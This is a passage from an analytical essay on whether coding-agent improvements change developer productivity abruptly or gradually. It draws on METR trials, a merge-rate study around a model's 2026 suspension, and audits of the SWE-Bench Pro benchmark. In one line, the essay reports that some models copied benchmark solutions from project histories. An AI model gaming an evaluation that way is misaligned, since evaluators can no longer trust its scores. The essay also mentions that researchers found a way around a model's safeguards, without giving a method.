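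Real workers can also do better by handing over only some tasks, because an agent succeeds every time on some of them. In METR's results for GPT-5, this was true of about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose a worker in the six-hour example can recognise that third in advance and hands over only those tasks. With a model whose horizon is six hours, they save 4.55 hours on each, or about 1.5 hours per task across all their work. Handing over everything to the same model would lose them 27 minutes a task. Learning which tasks to hand over saves more time here than doubling the horizon from 6 to 12 hours would save a worker who cannot tell which tasks are suitable. It also makes the threshold less sharp, since people can learn to recognise suitable tasks a few at a time.

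The saving at the threshold is zero only for the person who decides whether to hand over the task. If the 40 hours for an unnoticed failure fall on the employer or a colleague, the worker will ignore them and start handing over tasks at a success rate of 24%, which requires a horizon of only 1.6 hours. The total time per task then jumps from six hours to nine, and handing over leaves the firm worse off until the horizon reaches 7.4 hours. Huang and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which workers acting rationally can delegate too much and check too little, so a better model can abruptly make a firm worse off.

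### When the gain itself is abrupt

Output can jump visibly when a team has to spend a fixed amount of time reorganising before agents can take over its work. Suppose a team does 200 of these six-hour tasks a year and would first have to spend 100 hours writing automatic tests and changing its review process. At a horizon of 7.4 hours, agents would save it no time, so it would not reorganise. To recover the 100 hours within a year, it needs to save half an hour per task, which takes a horizon of 9.4 hours. If it reorganises at that point, its yearly saving jumps from zero to 100 hours, although in the first year this only offsets the time spent reorganising. The jump would happen when the team reorganises, possibly long after the release that made the change worthwhile.

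The gain from a better model can be very steep when work involves a long chain of steps. The economist Michael Kremer explored such chains in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's explanation that if any one step in this model fails, the entire production process fails. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends the model and treats a firm's output as the product of its workers' outputs, so halving one worker's output halves the firm's.

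If the six-hour task has ten steps and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, it completes the task 60% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes 74%. A gain of two percentage points on a benchmark of single steps would therefore raise the saving from 32 minutes to nearly two hours. At 93% per step, the agent finishes only 48% of the tasks, so the worker would not hand them over at all. The curve is still smooth, but with releases a few weeks apart, the change could easily look like a jump.

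There is some evidence that agents fail in this way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on tasks of increasing length in over 10,000 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by roughly the same factor with each added step, as it would if the steps failed independently. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some critical length.

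Multiplying success rates measured on short tasks can still overestimate success on long ones. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments in which two open models did the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. In all four, the models were less accurate on the opening steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause, though they accounted for only about half of the effect in one model. Zhao also proves that METR's curves cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, as Ord now believes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same curve.

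Chains also affect where people check AI's work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a firm can let AI run several steps in a row and have a person check only the last. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it removes the checks in between. In one example, a hard step takes a person six hours and an easy one takes eight (the paper gives no units, so hours are only illustrative). Checking the AI's work takes 3.5 hours for the hard step and four for the easy one. A chain of both ends with the easy step, so each attempt also takes four hours to check. On a scale of AI quality from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it for only the easy step from 0.5 to about 0.92, and hands over both steps as a chain above that.

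At each threshold, the number of hours saved by further improvement jumps, though the firm's total hours do not. Between 0.5 and 0.92, the total falls from 14 hours to about 10.3. Between 0.92 and 1, it falls to 4 hours, so each point of quality saves roughly nine times as many hours as before. If capability improved steadily, this firm would save time slowly for a long period and then rapidly, without any unusual release at the turning point.

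The order of the steps matters as well. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm does best without AI. If the two steps AI does well are next to each other, the firm gives both to AI and checks the result once. The same model could therefore transform one team's work and leave another's unchanged, even if the teams differ only in the order of their steps.

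The paper also finds that in real workflows AI tends to carry out several steps in a row, and that the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do. This supports the idea of chains, but as a snapshot it cannot show whether firms switch suddenly. The paper's model assumes that a failed chain will eventually succeed if the worker keeps retrying it. That is probably too optimistic, because METR's agents usually got the same result every time they attempted a task.

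A single release is most likely to bring a true jump on particular tasks. METR's curve averages many tasks, and a model's success rate on one of them can change far more than the average. On the four machine-learning problems that greatly raised Opus 4.6's horizon, its predecessor succeeded in at most half of its runs and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. If someone's job consisted of tasks like these, under the example's assumptions, the new model would raise the time they save from nothing to over three hours a task. A team with a narrow, repetitive workload should therefore test a new model on its own tasks, however small the gain in headline scores.

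### Many workers with different thresholds

If individuals switch abruptly but at different thresholds, the overall change can still be gradual. Suppose the thresholds for different tasks and workers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 7.4 hours, with about two-thirds of them between 2.5 and 22 hours. A release that lengthens the horizon by 20%, a typical gain by the estimate in the previous section, would switch at most 7% of the tasks, and a doubling would switch at most a quarter. If two-thirds of the thresholds instead lay between 6.2 and 8.9 hours, the same 20% gain could switch 38% of the tasks at once.

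Much of the dispute between the threshold view and the gradual view therefore depends on how closely the thresholds cluster. They could be fairly close together among programmers who use the same agents and have automatic tests that make checking easy. Across the whole economy they must be very spread out, since METR expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Willison and Karpathy could then be right about a sudden change in their own field, while figures for all workers show only gradual change.

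Individual workers may also switch only partly. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who needs a mix of different kinds of output, while the AI tool produces only a fixed mix and takes the worker's time to supervise. The worker starts using the tool above one threshold and uses it all the time above a higher one, with stable part-time use in between. Both thresholds depend on how the worker's skills match the job, so two people with the same job title can start at different times. Adoption can still be fast in this model, because just above the point where a tool first becomes worthwhile, a small improvement greatly widens the range of uses worth adopting.

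### The rest of the project

Even a large saving on one kind of task may do little for a whole project. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and everything else stays the same, making the coding s times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/s)

Coding twice as fast makes the whole project go 1.18 times as fast. Coding ten times as fast raises that to 1.37, and instant coding to 1.43. Amdahl's law describes this limit. In the six-hour example, an agent that never failed would still need briefing and checking, so the project would go only 1.29 times as fast. With a 12-hour horizon, the worker hands over all the coding and saves an hour on each task, and the project goes 1.05 times as fast.

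Checking imposes a similar limit. Lijo points out that if experts keep spending 109 minutes reviewing work that would take them 404 minutes to do, even a perfect, instantaneous model cannot make them more than 3.7 times as fast. Whole economies may face such a limit too. According to pushandutt's *How to AI?*, the economists Jones and Tonetti find in simulations that the shrinking set of tasks that still need people can hold back output for a long time, even when AI makes most other tasks extremely productive.

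Amdahl's law assumes that the other 70% of the project does not change. But a new model might also speed up testing or documentation, and people can spend the time they save on the remaining work. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, and the value of the output depends on the qualities of those tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others. To illustrate, suppose a worker splits their time equally between three tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the other two each get 50% more time, and the output is worth 2.25 times as much.

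Real work rarely improves in proportion to the time spent on it, so the true effect is likely to be much smaller. But bottleneck tasks can still gain from automation elsewhere, and automating one task changes whether it is worth automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even when machine quality improves smoothly.

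## The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time that day. The directive required it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

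Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm. He was using a script to query it about once a minute, and it began returning an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

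The withdrawal is an unusually good test of a single model because in June 2026 the same people had Fable 5, lost it and got it back while working on the same projects, at times that did not depend on how their work was going. After an ordinary release, the first people to switch tend to be the keenest, and they may save their hardest tasks for the new model, which makes it look worse than it is.

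### How Hua compared the developers

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied the episode using public records on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Claude Code can credit the model by name in the changes it helps write, and some developers include that credit in the pull request description. Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 between 26 May and 15 July but never named Fable 5.

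Opus 4.8 was the strongest Claude model available during the suspension. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of bug fixes and new features from real projects, Anthropic had reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua estimates a confidence interval of about 6.4 to 15.2 points for that 10.8-point gap.

The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days of opening. Hua used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the Fable 5 users' merge rate when they lost or regained the model and subtracts the control group's change over the same days. If both groups' merge rates fall by 2 points over a holiday weekend, the drops cancel out. Each developer is also compared with their own baseline, so consistent differences in how selectively developers merge do not distort the estimate. The final estimate averages the results of comparing the suspension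 with the three days before it and with the two weeks after it. This approach assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have changed by the same amount if the government had not intervened.

With access to Fable 5, the merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than without it, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

To check the method, Hua also compared the two weeks before the release with the suspension. Fable 5 was unavailable in both periods, so the estimate should have been about zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero. But the gap between the groups changed more between these two periods than it did when Fable 5 was released or withdrawn, so Hua could not have detected a true effect of one or two points from the suspension.

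Other variants of the analysis gave estimates between −0.1 and +3.7 points. Only one of about 18 was statistically significant, which is roughly what would be expected by chance. The significant variant included all the developers' pull requests, whether or not they named a model, and weighted each developer equally (+3.6 points, interval +0.1 to +7.1). Most of the variants that limit the influence of the busiest developers gave estimates of around 3.5 points, and Hua accepts that the gain may be a few points larger for a typical developer than for the average pull request.

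### Few went back to Fable 5

In the first three days, 82% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, under 1% named Fable 5 and 75% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after access returned, only 27% named Fable 5.

A third of the group's pull requests in those two weeks credited Claude without naming a model, and most of those came from a single developer with a custom footer. Among the pull requests that named a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%. It is therefore not safe to conclude that most of these developers had tried both models and saw little difference.

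The model was also less convenient to use when it returned. Anthropic at first let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and a new safety filter flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about both. Anthropic had also just released Sonnet 5. The 27% is therefore poor evidence of what developers thought of the model.

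Having access to Fable 5 is not the same as using it, which dilutes the main result. Access raised the share of pull requests naming the model by 54 points on average. Hua scales up the estimate to account for this and gets +2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Comparing the same developers' Fable 5 pull requests with their others also gave +2.7, although in that comparison the developers had chosen which model to use for each task.

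### Five upgrades nobody was forced to make

Estimates from a single 19-day episode have wide intervals, so Hua also looked at ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026. For each upgrade, Hua selected developers who used the old model in the week before the release and the new one in the week after, and compared their merge rates between the two weeks.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Developers who switched | Change in merge rate (points) |
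|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five | | 1,208 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

These developers chose to switch, so this comparison is weaker in principle than the one from the suspension. Hua argues that early switchers are probably better with new tools, which should make the new model look better, but the merge rate did not rise. A fault in Claude Code probably explains one of the falls, because it made both the old and the new model worse in the days after Opus 4.7 came out. When Hua subtracted the change among developers who had not switched, the overall estimate was −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9).

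The table also shows how hard it is to judge one release this way. Hua calculates that detecting a 3-point change would require 650 to 1,500 developers who switched, but no upgrade had more than 458.

Hua then measured finished work and found that, across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This null result is much less conclusive than the one for the merge rate, because the data cannot exclude a 10% gain in output within a week, which most managers would welcome. Anthropic released five Opus upgrades between February and September. If each had the average effect, a developer who adopted them all would merge about 13% more by the end, but the same interval compounded over five upgrades runs from 22% less to 63% more. Small gains of this kind could add up to a large change within a year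 without being detectable at any single release.

### What a merge can't show

The merge rate had little room to rise. In the week before the upgrades, developers who were about to switch got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of those developers got all of theirs merged. Among the Fable 5 users, about 8% of pull requests stayed unmerged during the suspension. The interval for the effect of using Fable 5 on a pull request extends to +8.0 points, so the suspension alone cannot rule out that nearly all of these would have got merged with the model, though the upgrades place a much tighter limit on the possible effect.

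Hua responds that outcomes with more room to improve did not change either. About three-quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share changed by 0.0 points both with Fable 5 (−5.8 to +5.8) and after the upgrades (−1.9 to +1.8). Among developers with at least one unmerged pull request in the week before an upgrade, those who switched did 1.3 points worse than those who did not, though the interval ran from −6.9 to +4.3.

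A more serious problem is that most developers merge their own pull requests. In a sample of 2,019 that Hua checked, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, 90% had no approval from another account, and the median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. Even developers with no public tie to the project mostly merged their own work, probably because many have permissions that GitHub does not display. A merge in this data therefore means that the person directing the agent was satisfied. Hua acknowledges this, and says that the estimates are too small if differences between models appear mainly when somebody else reviews the code. The defence for using merges is that there is no better public signal of whether a developer thought the code worth keeping.

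Developers also usually open a pull request at the end of a session, after they have corrected the agent's mistakes. If a developer spends an hour correcting Opus 4.8's work and ten minutes correcting Fable 5's, and both changes are merged, the merge rate is the same. Nor would the merge rate have shown the drop in corrections that won Willison over to agents. The weekly count would reflect that drop only if developers spent the time they saved on more pull requests.

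The periods compared are also short. Fable 5 was first available for only three days, which gave developers little time to find out what it was good for, and Hua describes those days as an unusual part of their work. The upgrades involved no interruption and still gave the same result. But each upgrade comparison covers only one week before and one week after, so neither analysis could detect a benefit that appears only after a month of learning to use the model.

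Hua measures quality indirectly in two ways. Developers reverted 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests from the Fable 5 group within 30 days, a rate of 0.3%, the same as for Opus 4.8. After the upgrades, the share of pull requests that failed an automated check changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Both measures would catch broken code, but not working code that is hard to maintain.

Hua compared the size of tasks among the 54 developers in the sample who used both models. Their Fable 5 pull requests changed about 16% more lines, but the interval runs from −9% to +48%, which Hua considers too noisy to interpret. Relative to developers who did not switch, those who did showed little change after the upgrades in the length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or how often they proposed new features.

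Hua agrees that only a randomised trial could measure time saved, but points out that trial participants know someone is watching, often ignore the tool they are assigned, and usually work on tasks the researchers chose.

Finally, only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. During the suspension, 84 of the 253 active Fable 5 users opened any pull request that credited Claude. The others may have switched to another company's agent, in which case the comparison is no longer between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Hua reran the analysis on all 76,907 pull requests from the group, labelled or not, and got +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). That makes a large hidden effect less likely, though this larger sample includes a lot of work that had nothing to do with Claude.

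### What SWE-Bench Pro leaves out

The 10.8-point lead is the other half of the puzzle. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 1,865 tasks drawn from the histories of 41 software projects. The team built it at the data company Scale AI and published 731 of the tasks. An agent gets the code as it stood before a change and has to produce the change. It passes if the project's tests for the new behaviour succeed and the older tests still do. The original solutions average 107 lines across four files, so the tasks are substantial.

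The tasks are also unusually well specified. Deng and colleagues added a list of requirements to each one and, where needed, the exact names of the functions that the tests would call, so that a correct solution would not fail over an unstated detail. They note that real tasks often lack this information. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model carries out a clear specification, and does not test whether it can interpret a vague request or revise code after a colleague objects.

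OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives the two figures behind that estimate, 27.4% from an automated pipeline and 34.1% from human annotators. It also describes a corrected version of the benchmark, whose makers revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details that the task never specified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found overly lenient tests, which barely checked the required function, more often than overly strict ones. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions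 from the projects' histories.

Opus 5.5 has since scored 89.9%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 66% of the broken ones. Some of the recent gains may therefore come from passing faulty tests rather than writing better software.

Passing even a sound test is easier than satisfying a careful reviewer. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68%, so METR used that rate instead of 100% as the baseline for the models. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.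 On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. The upgrade from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 barely increased the number of changes the maintainers would accept, but many failures became less serious, because changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The next upgrade, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly improved code quality.

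METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, since they had only one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, was also well behind those Hua compared. Even so, maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, while Hua's developers merged nearly everything they opened. A better model has far more room to make a difference where strangers review the code.

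### Italy in 2023 and Copilot in 2022

Governments had cut developers off from AI before. From 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Two groups of economists and management researchers compared Italian GitHub users with users in neighbouring or similar countries and reached different conclusions.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed over 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no overall effect on output, but less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, with the largest losses among the less experienced. It measured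 productivity by counting new projects, code changes and pull requests.

Bonabi and colleagues think the shorter study missed the effect because software development runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, which take longer than four days. If they are right, Hua's three-day and one-week windows may also be too short. Hua cites only the shorter study as having a similar result. In both studies, the comparison was also less clear because Italians could get round the ban with a VPN and still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model.

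The ban removed a whole product, so its effect should be larger than that of swapping one strong model for another. Yet a 6.4% effect would fall well within Hua's interval for weekly merged pull requests, so Hua's method might have failed to detect even the loss of ChatGPT.

The June 2022 upgrade to the model behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers a closer comparison. Copilot supported Python from its launch in October 2021 but did not support R, a programming language with similar uses. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) matched 1,187 Python packages with as many R packages and counted commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project. After the launch, Python packages gained about 5.6 commits per quarter relative to R. After the upgrade, they gained a further 2.1, or about 12% of their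 average before Copilot. The increase in maintenance work was statistically significant, but the increase in new features was not.

This seems to contradict Hua, but differences between the two studies could explain it. The 2022 model was weak enough to leave a lot of room for improvement, and the researchers could watch for months instead of a week. However, they compared projects, so some of the extra commits may have come from new contributors. Copilot was also in a technical preview for its first three quarters, and the better model arrived just as the tool was reaching more developers. Some of the 12% is therefore probably due to more people using Copilot, and the data cannot show how much.

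### Was the older model already good enough?

Hua suggests that Fable 5 made no visible difference because developers mostly give agents tasks that Opus 4.8 could already do, rather than the hard problems that separate the two models on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua cites a survey in which more than half of Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they could fully hand off at most a fifth of their work. Descriptions and file counts also stayed stable after the upgrades, which suggests that developers did not give the new models more ambitious work.

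The high merge rate is weaker support for Hua's explanation than it looks, because it would be just as high if Opus 4.8 often fell short and developers repaired its work before opening the pull request. In that case a better model could already be saving them hours, whereas on Hua's account it adds almost nothing until people change what they ask for. Records of how long developers spent correcting each model's work would show which explanation is right, but GitHub does not have them.

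Neither explanation weakens the threshold view much, since on that view most releases should change little. Willison and Karpathy place the threshold in the winter of 2025–26, and by June 2026 Opus 4.8 was well past it. Hua's method cannot test their claim, because pull requests that name a Claude model became common only in December 2025, after the release of Opus 4.5. Searches for Sonnet 4.5's credit line, for instance, return 52 pull requests from November and 1,987 from December.

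Fable 5's users each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. This is modest evidence that Fable 5 itself did not cross a new threshold for everyday coding. If it had, its users should have started giving it larger tasks and then struggled when they lost it. But Hua had no reliable control group for these counts, and few people could have come to depend on the model in three days.

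The gradual view also predicted a flat line, but for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect anyone to redesign their work around a model within three days, or within a week of an upgrade. The result mainly challenges a simpler belief, encouraged by launch tables, that ten more points on a coding benchmark mean noticeably more finished work as soon as people switch.

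## Software development since the coding agents of late 2025

Willison and Karpathy say coding agents crossed a threshold in the winter of 2025–26. If they are right, developers should have started handing much more work to agents around the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and trials and usage counts should differ before and after that winter.

### When developers began to hand over whole tasks

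Some developers put the change earlier. *It's Over* (Morgan, 2026) dates it to the summer of 2025, when Claude Code was first attracting attention. Morgan, an iPhone app developer, wrote one small component by hand, showed it to Claude, and now considers writing code by hand to be over.

An engineer on the team behind .NET, Microsoft's software platform, calls a Saturday in October 2025 an inflection point. The engineer used a phone at a child's birthday party to assign more than 20 open issues to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, and had reviewed 22 pull requests by the evening. Most were reasonable attempts. One took five minutes to review and fixed a bug that might have taken the engineer a day to find. Another went through more than 20 rounds of changes before the team gave up on it. The agent was running Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5, both older than Opus 4.5.

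By the winter, other developers were giving coding agents larger jobs. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Aaron Friel asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite a whole tool in another programming language with full compatibility. He chose the task because it would take longer than the talk. According to *How Codex is built* (2026), by February 2026 Peter Steinberger was using Codex to write all of OpenClaw, his open-source agent, and preferred to let Codex run for long stretches. Neither is a neutral source, since Friel worked for OpenAI and Steinberger was about to join it.

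A blogger called threddyrex used Opus 4.5, the model that Willison credits, to port a server from C# to Rust. Threddyrex still split the job into 12 to 15 scenarios and took the agent through them one at a time.

These accounts run from summer 2025 to February 2026 and involve different tasks. A clearly described bug is easy to hand over because a person can check the fix in minutes, so it makes sense that some developers were handing over bugs months before anyone handed over a rewrite. The dates are close enough to suggest a fairly rapid change among programmers, but they do not link it to a particular release.

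### METR's two trials

METR has run two randomised trials of whether AI makes developers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, which tested the tools available from February to June 2025. The trial involved 16 developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards.

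Each developer listed bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The tasks took two hours on average.

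Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Developers who know a large project well have the least to gain from an agent, and only 44% of those studied had used Cursor before, so the result is a poor guide to programmers in general. But it shows that experienced people can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with the testimony about late 2025.

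METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
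| From August 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup, although both later intervals include zero. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The trial also cannot show whether the November models caused the change, because it began about three months before Opus 4.5 came out and the estimates pool all the tasks.

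The main problem was that developers kept their best uses of AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. For example, suppose AI would cut the time by 60% on three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and by 10% on the other seven. The average saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds the first three, the trial measures 10%.

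TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. It rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the sample. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but they still leave out anything as extreme as the task that takes 2 hours instead of 20.

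### Does refusing to work without AI show that practice changed?

METR also struggled to recruit developers. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

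This is good evidence that these developers had changed how they worked, and stronger than a favourable survey answer, because they were turning down money to avoid going back. But METR had also cut the pay by two-thirds, which it thinks probably contributed to their refusals.

The refusals are much weaker evidence about productivity. Someone can prefer working with an agent because it is less tiring, even if it saves no time, and developers in the first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The refusals also don't show when the change happened. METR links them to the spread of agents such as Claude Code and Codex throughout 2025, and gives no monthly figures that would show any jump after November.

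In a separate survey between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected a difference, because people use AI for things that would have taken a long time but matter little, such as an interactive dashboard for their data.

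METR doubts that the true gains are this large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the increase in value.

On one question, respondents estimated their gain in value from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. They gave the first figure from memory a year later. METR's trial measured a slowdown in that same period, but it studied different people and measured speed rather than value. Most respondents evidently felt that AI had become more useful over the year. Because the estimates are a year apart, we can't tell from them whether the gain jumped in November or grew steadily.

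### Counts of agents' work

Usage counts do not rely on memory, but they can mislead when labelling changes. Hua found that the number of pull requests crediting Sonnet 4.5 jumped in December 2025. Developers had been using the model since at least October, so most of the jump probably came from a change in how Claude Code credits its work. According to METR, Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits in early 2026, but there is no earlier count to compare that figure with.

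Microsoft's .NET team has published monthly figures on the pull requests that people asked the Copilot coding agent to write for its main repository. The success rate is the share of these pull requests that were merged, excluding any still open.

| Month | Agent pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 24 | 41.7% |
| June | 13 | 69.2% |
| July | 23 | 69.6% |
| August | 36 | 60.0% |
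| September | 16 | 62.5% |
| October | 86 | 58.8% |
| November | 75 | 69.0% |
| December | 87 | 72.4% |
| January 2026 | 182 | 71.2% |
| February | 196 | 69.7% |
| March (to the 22nd) | 140 | 72.1% |

The number of pull requests rose in two steps. In October it reached about four times the average of the previous four months, with about a quarter of that month's pull requests coming from the Saturday of the birthday party. It then more than doubled in January. The January rise fits the threshold view, but the October rise came before the November models.

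The success rate rose by ten points between October and November. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, too late to explain most of that rise, and the rate has barely changed since. The agent could still have improved if the engineers gave it harder tasks as they came to trust it.

OpenAI's public repository for Codex shows a clearer break. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

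| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' work | Days with at least 24 hours' work |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

After a flat second half of 2025, the share of days with at least 24 hours' work rose fivefold in one quarter. The 90% intervals before and after the rise, 0.5% to 2.0% and 4.1% to 6.5%, do not overlap. The timing roughly matches Willison and Karpathy's threshold, although OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and the share kept growing in the spring. The share was higher in early 2025, at 2.0%, than in the rest of that year, but the data for that quarter covered only 101 working days.

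The estimates of hours are much less certain than the trend. For the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Agents may also write code that a person would have skipped. In the .NET repository, tests made up 66% of the lines in the agent's merged changes, compared with 50% in a sample of human changes.

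### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers a far larger group: tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers, studied between 5 January and 29 April 2026. During this period, engineers began using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that run from the command line. They had already had other versions of Copilot in their code editors for several years.

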